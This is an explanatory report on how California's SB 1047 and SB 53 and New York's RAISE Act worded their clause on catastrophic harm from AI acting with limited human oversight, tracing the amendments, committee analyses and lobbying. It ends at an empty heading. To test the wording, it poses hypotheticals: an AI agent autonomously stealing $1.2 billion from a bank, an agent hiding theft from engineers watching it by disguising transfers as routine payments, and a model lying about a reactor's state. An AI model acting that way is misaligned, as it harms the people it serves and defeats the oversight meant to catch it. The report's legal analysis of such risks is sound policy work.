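# How California and New York drafted the legal definition of catastrophic harm from AI acting without human oversight, 2024 to 2026

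## What the clause does and how a bill's wording changes

Between February 2024 and March 2026, lawmakers in California and New York worked on three bills about companies that develop frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Legislators usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them. Each bill defines a class of disaster that the companies must guard against or report on. Part of each definition covers severe harm from an AI model that acts with little or no human control and does what would be a crime if a person did it. This part has no official name, so this report calls it the "autonomous-conduct clause". Its wording changed several times, sometimes by only a word or two, and these changes affected which disasters the bills covered.

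### The three bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer, before training a model, to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. It also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the bill's term for the disasters it listed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reprints at length, he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

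Wiener's next bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is mainly a disclosure law and has no ban on release. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The largest developers must publish how they assess and limit "catastrophic risk", the term that replaced "critical harm". Developers must also report serious incidents to the state and may not punish certain employees who warn of dangers.

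In New York, Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text as passed. That text used the term "critical harm" and, like SB 1047, barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature later rewrite it. The rewritten version closely follows SB 53 and became law in March 2026.

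### Coverage and harm

Whether these bills apply to a model depends on training compute and money, not on the model's autonomy. SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, at a cost above $100 million. The RAISE Act of June 2025 used the same two thresholds and also required the developer to have spent over $100 million in total on training such models. SB 53 keeps the compute threshold, drops the training-cost threshold, and places its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York adopted the same arrangement in 2026. California's bills do mention autonomy when they define artificial intelligence, but only as a property that varies from system to system, so it doesn't exclude any system.

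So the law covers a model above the threshold even if it only answers questions, but may not cover a small agent that runs unattended with access to bank accounts, however much damage that agent could do. Newsom warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 targeted. The legislature acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day call for further legislation.

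Autonomy matters once a developer is already covered by the law and has to work out what it must prevent or disclose. The effect of the definition of harm depends on the duties attached to it. In SB 1047 and the RAISE Act of June 2025, the definition set the scope of a prohibition, so a narrower clause would have left fewer grounds for keeping a model off the market. In SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, it determines which dangers a large developer's published safety framework must address. It also affects what developers must report, because harm resulting from a catastrophic risk is a reportable incident, with a deadline of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

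Every version of the definition also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that part can apply when a person does the harm with the model's help. SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE Act had separate rules on reporting incidents in which a model acts on its own in ways no user asked for. Those rules applied whether or not the incident involved a crime, as long as it showed that the risk of a critical harm had grown.

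### The elements of the clause

In a hypothetical case, a bank gives an AI agent the credentials to settle payments. Over a weekend, with nobody watching, the agent moves $1.2 billion into accounts from which the bank cannot recover the money.

The clause applies only when the model itself acts. It would not apply if the agent had only explained to a thief how to get into the payment system, because the thief would then have been the one acting.

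The next part of the clause, the autonomy condition, sets how little human control there must be. An agent left unwatched over a weekend is an easy case. Harder cases are a clerk who clicked "approve" on a batch of 40,000 transfers without reading them, and a criminal who told the agent to take the money and left it to work out how. The criminal chose the goal, but no human supervised what the agent did. The answer in such cases may depend on wording that the drafters kept changing, including whether the clause refers to intervention, oversight or both, and whether it allows a little human control or only a token amount.

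The bills also differ in how much harm they require. SB 1047 set the threshold at $500 million in damage or "mass casualties", without saying how many casualties that meant. The RAISE Act of June 2025 required $1 billion in damage or 100 people dead or seriously injured. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, in a single incident. The bank example meets all of these thresholds, but if the agent had moved $700 million, it would have met only SB 1047's.

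The harm must also be causally linked to the developer, and the bank's agent may run on a model that one company trained and another adapted. SB 1047 covered harm that the model caused or materially enabled. The June 2025 RAISE Act tied the harm to the developer's own use, storage or release of the model, with a further rule for cases where another person intervenes and does the damage. Both bills used the term "critical harm", which refers to the harm itself. SB 53 instead defines "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will materially contribute to such harm.

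The crime condition, which says what sort of crime the conduct must amount to, causes the most difficulty. Some test has to separate theft from lawful competition, since a trading model that lawfully outcompetes its rivals might also cost them a billion dollars. Borrowing from criminal law saves the drafters from writing a separate code of wrongs for AI. But most crimes require a mental state, such as intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as outward conduct. When a driver kills a pedestrian, the same outward conduct may be murder, manslaughter or no crime at all, depending on what the driver intended or ignored. The law has no established test for finding intent in an AI model.

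Drafters in both states wrote the condition as a hypothetical, asking whether the conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it. This leaves open what the imagined human intended. A clerk who sent $1.2 billion to the wrong accounts by mistake would not be a thief, but one who meant to keep the money would be, even if the transfers looked identical. Early drafts of SB 1047 assumed that the imagined human had whatever mental state the crime requires. On that reading, a machine's pure accident could count. The final SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE Act limited the condition to crimes that require a culpable mental state. This excludes strict liability offences, which need no guilty mind, but does not settle whether anyone must find an equivalent of intent in the model. SB 53 names a handful of crimes but leaves the same question open, because the definitions of murder and theft include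 mental elements.

### How a California bill changes

The legislator who carries a California bill is its author. Its "sponsors" are outside groups that promote it and often help to write it. SB 1047 had three, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The last two also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project. (In New York the word means the legislator.)

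A bill goes through committees and a floor vote in one house, then in the other. If the second house changes the bill, the first must agree to the changes before it goes to the governor. Each amendment produces a new dated version of the text, called a print. LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists twelve prints of SB 1047, ten of them amended. FastDemocracy's log of the bill's progress, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), shows that four of those ten were "author's amendments", which Wiener made while the bill was in committee, with no committee vote logged. Five followed a committee's vote to pass the bill "as amended", and one came on the Assembly floor. For SB 53, FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) shows two author's amendments, four amended versions that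 followed committee votes, and one from the Assembly floor.

These labels describe how wording entered a bill, but they don't reliably show who thought of it. Wiener could introduce a phrase that a company had asked for as an author's amendment, and a committee could approve language that Wiener had offered it.

Committee analyses are more informative. Staff write an analysis before a hearing to explain the bill to members, and it usually contains a statement from the bill's author, extracts from letters for and against, and lists of supporters and opponents. A good one also describes each proposed amendment and the reason for it.

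### How a New York bill changes

New York adds a letter to a bill's number for each amended print. The RAISE Act began in the Assembly as A6453 and passed as A6453-B. The heading of that final print records two occasions when a committee sent the bill out to be amended and reprinted, then took it back. It does not include the reasons or the name of anyone who asked for a change.

The larger change came after passage. A New York governor can veto a bill, sign it, or sign it in exchange for a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes the law just signed. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), a guide by the open-government advocacy group Reinvent Albany, describes the process. The governor, the leaders of both houses, the bill's sponsors and their staffs negotiate in private. The governor's signing memorandum usually outlines the deal but may leave out specifics,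 and the public sees the exact wording only when a legislator introduces the amendment. The agreement is informal, and the original text remains law until the governor signs the amendment.

Gounardes introduced the Senate version of the amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), about three weeks after Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The June text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, March 19, 2026, which was eight days before Hochul signed the amendment. *S. 8828* repeals the whole June article and replaces it with a new one, so there is no record of word-by-word edits between the two.

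### What the records can prove

Showing that a particular party asked for a particular phrase requires a document that connects the two, such as a letter proposing the words, a statement by the bill's author about why they changed, or an analysis that attributes the change. Such documents exist for some provisions. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) examined a rule that excluded harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. Committee staff pointed out that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. They reported what the bill's author and sponsors had meant the rule to do and presented the narrower replacement as the committee's own, which is enough to establish who changed the rule and why.

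Even when a group's complaint is on record, the change that follows may not be the one it wanted. The same analysis quotes the California Chamber of Commerce on the "limited duty exemption", which let developers certify before training that a model would be harmless. The Chamber objected that nobody could know this about a model that did not yet exist. The committee agreed that the provision made little sense and removed it, so no covered developer could be exempted from the bill's duties. The Chamber opposed the bill and is very unlikely to have wanted this result.

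The record for SB 53 is less specific. In September 2025, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They listed tighter definitions among the changes but did not link any definition to a particular opponent. They also wrote that some groups might not have had time to update their positions because the latest text was only days old.

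Lists of supporters and opponents seldom show what a group thought of a bill's specific wording. The registered opponents of SB 1047 in June 2024 included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, but their registration does not show that either had a view on autonomous conduct. Public statements are often just as broad. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the act's alignment with California's law as a whole.

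The talks in New York were private, but City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul opened with a text nearly identical to SB 53. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Together these are good evidence that she wanted California's text as a package, but they do not show that anyone objected to New York's own wording on autonomous conduct.

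Timing is the weakest evidence of why a bill's wording changed. If a phrase changes a week after a company writes to the bill's author, the letter may be the reason, but a contested bill attracts many letters every week.

### Timeline

Most of the California dates come from FastDemocracy's logs. For New York, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) and Pozza, Scott and White (2026) trace the bill from passage to the final amendment.

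| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 7, 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| May 21, 2024 | The California Senate passes it, 32 to 1 |
| June 20, 2024 | New print with the Assembly privacy committee's amendments |
| August 19 and 22, 2024 | Last two amended prints |
| August 28–29, 2024 | The Assembly passes SB 1047, 48 to 16, and the Senate agrees to the changes |
| September 29, 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
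| January 7, 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| March 5, 2025 | Bores introduces the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly |
| June 2025 | The New York legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| September 5, 2025 | Floor amendments recast SB 53 |
| September 12–13, 2025 | The Assembly passes SB 53, 59 to 7, and the Senate agrees to the changes |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 19, 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act, with a rewrite agreed |
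| January 6–8, 2026 | Legislators introduce the chapter amendment in both houses |
| March 11, 2026 | The amendment passes its second chamber |
| March 27, 2026 | Hochul signs the amendment, and the Act's start date becomes January 1, 2027 |

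## SB 1047 from February to June 2024: a model that "autonomously engages" in crime

### The first wording

SB 1047 contained the autonomous-conduct clause from the day Wiener introduced it. The first print, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined "hazardous capability" as a model's capacity to be used for any of four kinds of harm. One was at least $500 million of damage "by an artificial intelligence model that autonomously engages ..." that would violate the California Penal Code "if undertaken by a human". The others were the creation or use of weapons causing mass casualties, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and other threats of comparable severity.

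The autonomy condition was a single word, "autonomously", which the bill did not define. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee settled on a definition of artificial intelligence under which systems "may operate with varying levels of autonomy". Autonomy was therefore a matter of degree in that definition, although the harm clause required a model's conduct to be either autonomous or not. Neither passage would have helped a court decide whether a model acted autonomously when a clerk approved 40,000 transfers without reading them, or when a criminal set the goal and left the model to work out the rest.

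The crime condition was just as loose, because any violation of the Penal Code was enough, even a misdemeanour. The bill therefore relied almost entirely on the $500 million threshold to exclude minor wrongdoing. But that threshold could also have excluded some disasters. If a model killed 300 people but did little damage to property, the bill would have applied only if the deaths counted as "damage" or fell under the catch-all for comparable threats.

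The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and supported the bill, asked Wiener to drop the $500 million threshold for both cyberattacks and autonomous crime, but he kept it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for the April 2 hearing, quotes the institute's letter. In it, the institute argued that developers would find such a sum very hard to assess in early testing, and that they should deal with a dangerous ability whether or not the damage would provably exceed the threshold.

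### A definition built around misuse

The "autonomously engages" clause fitted awkwardly into a definition written with human misuse in mind. The bill defined a hazardous capability as one "to be used to enable" a listed harm, but when a model acts on its own, there may be nobody using it.

The duties in the February print had a similar gap. A developer could not begin training a model if there was an unreasonable risk that an individual, "or the covered model itself", might use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The matching rule on release mentioned only an individual, so, read literally, it did not clearly stop a developer from releasing a model that might commit a $500 million crime with nobody directing it.

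The bill's opening findings warned of weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons but did not mention crimes by AI models. Senate Judiciary Committee staff described the bill's central concern as the harm that malicious actors could do with powerful models.

### The changes of June 5

The clause changed little in the spring. Senate Judiciary staff summarised the March 20 print in the same terms as the February one, and the April 16 print repeats the original words exactly. By June 5, the clause had been amended so that the imagined human acted "with the necessary mental state" and the conduct had to cause either bodily harm or the theft of, or harm to, property.

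LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), a log of the bill's progress, lists the June 5 changes as author's amendments. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz marked up the new text and presented the changes as made after the Senate passed the bill. If that is right, the senators voted for the clause in its original form. The committee analyses from April and June do not name anyone who asked for either addition.

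Under the first print, a developer could have argued that a model without intentions never does what would be theft in a human, because theft requires intent. The new wording about mental state required the reader to assume that intent. Even if a software fault had misdirected the bank's money, the model would be compared to a clerk who meant to steal it.

Mowshowitz called this a technical fix. A commenter on the post thought it might make the bill much broader, because almost any act is a crime if done with the right state of mind. Giving someone basic information, for example, is usually innocent but can be criminal if the speaker means to help with a crime. The commenter noted that reading "autonomously" narrowly could exclude a model that merely informs a person. But that reading would also exclude a model that lies about the state of a nuclear reactor so that a human flips the wrong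 switch.

This worry was reasonable, because more depended on the word "autonomously" once the reader had to assume a guilty mind, and the bill still did not define the word.

Requiring bodily harm or harm to property narrowed the clause, though probably not by much. Few crimes do $500 million of damage without injuring anyone or taking or damaging property. Large-scale illegal wiretapping might be one, if the victims' losses came from exposed secrets. Mowshowitz doubted that the change would matter in practice. The drafting was also clumsy, since requiring bodily harm to "another human" implied that the model was human.

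### The privacy committee's rewrite

The Assembly privacy committee made the larger revision and approved the amended bill 8–0 on June 18. The committee's analysis shows the old and new wording together.

| Part of the definition | February 7 to April 16 | June 5 | Committee rewrite, June 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy condition | "autonomously engages" | "autonomously engages" | "autonomously engaging" |
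| Crime condition | Any Penal Code violation | Any Penal Code violation | "Serious or violent felony" |
| Mental state of the imagined human | Not mentioned | "Necessary" | "Requisite" |
| Amount of harm | $500 million | $500 million | Mass casualties or $500 million |
| Type of harm | Any damage | Bodily harm, or theft of or harm to property | No separate requirement |
| Harms left out | Those not much harder to cause without a covered model | Those not much harder to cause without a covered model that fails to qualify for the limited duty exemption | Those from publicly accessible information |

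The committee began by dropping the term "hazardous capability". The bill had listed the harms under that term and defined "critical harm" only by reference to the list. Committee staff moved the list under "critical harm" and rewrote the duties to refer to a model's ability to "cause or enable" such a harm. They presented this as a simplification, but the word "cause" affected the autonomous-conduct clause. Under the new wording, a developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model itself would cause a critical harm, so the rule no longer depended on an individual using the model.

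Staff gave a different reason for rewriting the release rule. Under the old text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, and staff thought this might only require them to try not to release one.

The committee then added mass casualties as an alternative to the $500 million damage threshold, for both cyberattacks and autonomous conduct. A model that killed 300 people would now meet the requirement without any calculation of damage. This made the threshold less important, but the committee kept it, although the Future of Life Institute had asked in April for its removal.

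The change from any Penal Code violation to a "serious or violent felony" narrowed the clause most. California law has fixed lists of serious and violent felonies, used mainly in sentencing repeat offenders. The lists include murder, robbery, arson, kidnapping and any felony in which the offender personally inflicts great bodily injury. They include grand theft only when it involves a firearm, and they leave out ordinary fraud and embezzlement. The bill did not cite the lists, but a court would very likely have used them because the phrase has an established meaning in California.

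On that reading, the bank's agent could take $1.2 billion without meeting the crime condition, because taking money electronically, without force or threats, is theft but not robbery. The catch-all might still have applied, but by then it covered only "grave harms to public safety and security", which doesn't obviously describe a bank's losses. But the clause would have covered a model that ran a chemical plant and released a gas that killed hundreds of people. A human who did that on purpose would be a murderer, and the clause still required assuming that purpose.

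The committee also struck the requirement of bodily harm or harm to property, perhaps because it added little once the clause was limited to serious and violent felonies.

The bill kept the word "autonomously", changing only its grammar, until later that summer, when a phrase about "limited human oversight" replaced it. Staff explained the new term and the new exemption but gave no reason for adding mass casualties, limiting the crimes or removing the requirement about the type of harm. Those three changes may be among the "various language changes" that staff said would clarify the bill.

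### The robot on a stabbing spree

Since February, the definition had covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". According to committee staff, Wiener and the sponsors meant this to exclude information from a model that people could easily find elsewhere. For example, a chatbot that repeats a page of a chemistry textbook gives a would-be poisoner little extra help. The test suits such cases because it measures how much the model helps a person.

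The exemption works badly when the model itself acts, as the staff's example of the stabbing robot showed. The robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife, so the exemption might have put the attack outside the bill. The same reasoning would exempt the bank's agent, because a dishonest employee with the same credentials could have sent the same money. In both cases, the danger is that a machine may commit a crime that no person decided to commit. The exemption doesn't address this danger because it depends on how easily a person could have committed the crime. Applied strictly, it would have limited the clause to crimes that people find hard to commit unaided.

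Even without the exemption, the June 5 print might not have covered a stabbing spree, which would hardly have caused $500 million in damage. The example fits the committee's own version better, because mass casualties were enough there.

Wiener had already adjusted the exemption on June 5. The new version compared a model's abilities with those of a person who could still have a covered model, but only one that qualified for the limited duty exemption because its developer had certified it as harmless. Mowshowitz welcomed the change because it measured what a new model added to the abilities people already had. But it did not solve this problem, since a robot with a knife still added nothing that its maker could not do by hand.

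The committee replaced the exemption with one for harms caused or enabled by information that a model outputs, if that information is "otherwise publicly accessible". The bill no longer excused a model's own conduct on the ground that a person could have done the same.

Staff admitted that the replacement had two problems. They thought it gave advanced AI some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that generally shields them from liability for what their users post. It also did not address public information that came from another advanced AI. Wiener agreed to keep working on the wording. Both problems concern what a model tells people, so they did not weaken the clause on autonomous conduct.

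### What supporters argued

Wiener's arguments in the two analyses were mostly about the size of models. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted Wiener as saying that existing models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed "warning signs" that much larger ones might. Wiener concluded that developers should test any model above the bill's computing threshold before deploying it. This argument supported testing for all the listed harms and included no separate reason for the clause on autonomous crime.

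The sponsors had different priorities. Of their published arguments, the one from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund comes closest to giving a reason for the clause, though it does not show who wrote the clause. The fund is the advocacy arm of a San Francisco nonprofit that organised a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. In the Senate analysis, it pointed to recent demonstrations of AI agents that could write code and take hundreds of actions "without human oversight". It also quoted a warning from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that developers now needed to check whether new models could copy themselves autonomously or cause catastrophic harm.

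Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group, said developers should test for "unexpected behaviors", monitor models after release and be ready to shut them down. Economic Security California Action wrote mainly about competition. It wanted the bill's rules on transparent pricing because Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models.

A campaign page for the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, listed "autonomously executed criminal activity" among the dangers and said current models were not capable of it.

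By June, autonomous AI had become more prominent in official analyses of the bill. Privacy committee staff opened their analysis with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems". The staff called the amended bill a strong framework for oversight in response to that danger.

### What opponents argued

The California Chamber of Commerce objected mainly to other parts of the bill. In April 2024 it said that developers might be liable for uses they could not control, and that the shutdown requirement would discourage them from sharing models openly. It also opposed the proposed state regulator and called the penalties excessive.

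CalChamber's only specific objection about autonomy concerned incident reports, not the harm definition. The first version of the bill required developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested. CalChamber complained that the bill did not define "unsafe." On April 16 Wiener limited the requirement to behavior that materially increased the risk of a hazardous capability being used, and by June 5 the provision no longer included the word "unsafe." These changes addressed the complaint, but their timing is the only evidence that it prompted them.

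The industry coalition that included CalChamber criticised the term "hazardous capability". In a letter quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, it called the assessment of such capabilities a novel concept out of line with federal policy, and argued that developers could not rule them out before training a model. These objections applied to the whole list of harms and did not single out autonomous crime. The June rewrite removed the term, but staff said this was to simplify the definitions, and the new list of harms was much like the old one.

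Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, told lawmakers in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory that SB 1047 would endanger open-source models, rely on standards that did not exist and fragment regulation. Between the April and June hearings, the number of groups registered as opposed rose from nine to nineteen. Two more, including the software trade group BSA, opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it, but the June analysis does not quote the amendments they wanted.

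Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, came closest to attacking the idea behind the clause. It told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill made developers speculate about "imagined threats of machines run amok", which it said had no basis in reality. Committee staff replied that leading researchers and the heads of AI companies had publicly taken such risks seriously. They quoted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supporting the bill.

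## SB 1047 from July to September 2024: "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision"

In the weeks after the privacy committee's hearing on June 18, 2024, the drafters of SB 1047 replaced both the autonomy condition and the crime condition in the autonomous-conduct clause. When the legislature passed the bill at the end of August, the clause no longer contained the word "autonomously".

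The California Legislature's final text still required that a model's conduct result in mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, but most of its other wording was new.

| Part of the clause | Privacy committee, June 18 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy condition | "autonomously engaging" | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Crime condition | "Serious or violent felony" | Penal Code crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" |
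| Getting or helping others to commit the crime | Not mentioned | "solicitation or aiding and abetting" |
| Mental state of the imagined human | "Requisite" | Not mentioned |
| Type of harm | No separate requirement | "death, great bodily injury, property damage, or property loss" |

### How little human control

The new condition is easier to prove than "autonomously" because it concerns what the people around the model were doing rather than the model itself. A court can find out who was on duty at the bank, what they could see and whether they could have stopped a payment, but it has no settled way to decide whether software acted of its own accord.

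The new condition also widened the clause. Under the June wording, a developer could argue that an agent did not act autonomously if a clerk had approved all 40,000 of its transfers, even without reading them. Under the final wording, the agent would probably meet the condition, because the clerk's approval is only limited oversight. An agent would probably also meet it if the criminal told it to take the money and left it to work out how. That agent is arguably not autonomous, because it followed an order, but nobody supervised how it carried out the order.

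The new condition may be narrower when people monitor an agent but it deceives them. Suppose three engineers watch every transfer as it happens, and the agent disguises the theft as routine payments. The agent acted autonomously in the ordinary sense of the word, but the developer could argue that having three engineers watch was extensive human oversight. The clause would then apply only if a court judged oversight by whether it worked.

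"Limited" is also vague. Nearly all supervision has limits, so a broad reading would cover most commercial uses of AI agents. A very literal reading would require some oversight and so exclude a model that nobody watched at all, though a court would be unlikely to accept that result. It is also unclear whether oversight, intervention and supervision must all be limited, or only one of them. This would matter if, for example, an engineer watched an agent all day but never stepped in, because only intervention would be limited.

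People who summarised the bill at the time seem to have missed the change in meaning. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* quotes the new words in full and then paraphrases them as harm "done autonomously". The legal blog Inside Global Tech used the phrase "unsupervised acts", which is narrower than the text because the text also covers acts under limited supervision. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which covers the bill after its August amendments, still describes a model that "autonomously engages" in criminal conduct.

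### Where "autonomously" survived

The final bill kept the word "autonomously" in its definition of a safety incident, which it required developers to report within 72 hours. One kind of incident was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

Courts usually presume that a legislature means different things when it uses different words in the same law. That presumption favours the broader reading of the harm clause, because if lawmakers had wanted it to cover only models acting on their own initiative, they could have reused the words in the incident definition. But the difference may be accidental, since drafters revised the bill many times and may have updated one passage and overlooked the other.

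The theft by the criminal's agent could be a critical harm under the new clause, but it would not be an incident of the autonomous kind, because the agent took the money at a user's request. The developer might still have to report it, because the unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable a critical harm was another kind of incident.

### Which crimes counted

The new crime condition brought back most of what the privacy committee had cut in June. Theft, fraud and embezzlement all require intent, so the bank's agent could again meet the condition by taking $1.2 billion without force or threats. The condition also covered misdemeanours that required one of the three listed mental states.

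The final clause was still narrower than the February version, which had included every Penal Code violation. Suppose a model drives thousands of cars, misreads a new type of road sign and kills 60 people in a weekend. The clause would cover the deaths only if a human who drove the same way would have been grossly negligent or worse. Ordinary carelessness would not be enough, even though California can convict a driver of misdemeanour manslaughter for it when someone dies.

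The restriction to the Penal Code also mattered because California puts many business crimes in other codes. Its main securities offences, for example, are in the Corporations Code. If a trading model manipulated a market and cost investors $2 billion, the clause would apply only if the conduct was also a Penal Code crime, such as theft by false pretences.

The final text dropped the instruction to imagine a human with the "requisite" mental state, which reopened a question that the June wording had settled. The reference to intent, recklessness and gross negligence may only sort crimes into types, so that theft counts because it is a type of crime that requires intent. Or the model's conduct may have to match the whole crime, including the mental part. On the second reading, a software fault that sent the bank's money to the wrong accounts would not count. The bank would need some sign of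 purpose, such as false invoices that the agent had created to hide the transfers.

Gross negligence makes the second reading easier to apply to deaths. A court judges gross negligence largely by comparing what someone did with what a careful person would have done. It could make that comparison for a model running a chemical plant without having to determine the model's intent. Gross negligence doesn't help with stolen money, because theft always requires intent.

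The words about solicitation and aiding and abetting made the final SB 1047 a partial exception to the rule that the clause covers only a model's own acts. An agent that hired someone online to burn down a refinery would not have set the fire itself, but a human who did the same would be guilty of soliciting arson. The clause could also apply to a model that told a thief how to get into a payment system, if a human who gave the same help would be an accomplice. The problem of a machine's mental state is harder here, because an accomplice must know what the other person intends and mean to help, and a chatbot may have no way of telling a thief from a security engineer.

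The requirement of death, serious injury or harm to property revived an idea from the June 5 print that the privacy committee had struck out. The requirement could exclude more now that the range of crimes was broad again, but it would have changed the outcome of few real cases.

### Cyberattacks

The bill treated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as a separate kind of critical harm, with the same thresholds but without the autonomy or crime conditions. It covered a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" an attack. If a hacker directed a model line by line to shut down the power grid, the autonomous-conduct clause might not apply because the hacker was in control. The cyberattack provision would apply, even if the model had only written out the steps for the hacker to follow.

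The difference makes sense if the autonomy condition was meant to limit a broad clause. Attacks on critical infrastructure are already a narrow category, but "crimes that require intent" covers far more. Without an autonomy condition, it might have included any $500 million fraud in which someone used a chatbot to write convincing letters.

The two provisions overlapped. The bill defined critical infrastructure to include systems whose loss would badly damage the state's economic security, which might well describe a large payment network. An agent that broke into one and disabled it could have met both definitions. But the definitions section did not define "cyberattack", and an agent that stole money using credentials the bank gave it would not obviously have carried one out. The autonomous-conduct clause fit that kind of theft better.

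### "Caused or materially enabled"

For every kind of harm, the bill required that a covered model, or a derivative of one, had "caused or materially enabled" it. The August amendments added the word "materially". Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives the example of a bad actor who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. If that person could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer's model did not materially enable the harm. Calvin said ordinary tort law already applied this standard. Mowshowitz agreed that the law would probably have worked this way anyway.

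When a model acts on its own, the word "caused" will often be enough to cover the harm, because there may be no person between the model and the harm. "Materially enabled" matters more when the model is part of a larger system. The bill excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to do the harm. For example, if the bank's agent used a covered model only to write notices to customers, and a separate program chose where the money went, the model's developer would not be responsible for the theft.

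The definition also excluded harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether a malicious actor could have caused the harm anyway.

That question is harder to answer when there is no malicious actor. Without this particular model, the agent would not have taken the bank's money. But the bank might have bought a rival's agent that would have done the same thing, so the developer could argue that releasing its model had made no difference. The exclusion did not specify whether a court should consider such substitutes. If a court did consider them, the developer could again have used something like the excuse in the stabbing-robot example, this time by comparing one machine with another.

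The rules on adapted models may also have contained a gap, though the drafters almost certainly did not intend one. Mowshowitz read the bill as leaving the original developer responsible when someone else spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data). But the definition of a derivative referred to fine-tuning whose cost "exceeds ten million dollars". Under a literal reading, an agent that a bank had fine-tuned for $2 million might have been neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless it counted as a copy combined with other software. A theft by that agent could then have fallen outside the definition of critical harm.

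### When the wording changed

The phrase "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" probably entered the bill in the print of July 3 or August 19. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists four amended prints after the hearing of the California Assembly's privacy committee, dated June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22. The June 20 print followed the committee's vote, and the text the committee had proposed still contained "autonomously engaging". Mowshowitz quotes the new wording in a guide to the bill as amended by the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which is the August 19 print.

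Two pieces of evidence suggest that the clause on limited human oversight was added in July rather than August. Calvin's overview of the August amendments doesn't mention it, although it describes changes as small as a clarification of when information counts as publicly accessible. Mowshowitz points out that "materially" was new in the definition of critical harm, but doesn't say the same of the oversight clause a few lines below.

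The July print also followed a vote in the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which passed the bill "as amended" by nine votes to one on July 2, according to FastDemocracy. This timing shows only that there was an opportunity to change the clause. The August 19 print also followed a committee vote.

Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* is some evidence to the contrary, as it says that the July print changed the training-cost threshold "but does little else". However, Context Fund opposed the bill and was mainly interested in open-source models, costs and the proposed regulator, so it may have left out a change to one of the four listed harms.

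None of this evidence is strong, because it depends on what commentators left out. The *Section-By-Section Summary* still used the February wording after the August amendments, so even a writer who knew the bill well could have missed the change. July is the more likely date, but the commentary does not prove it.

### What Anthropic asked for

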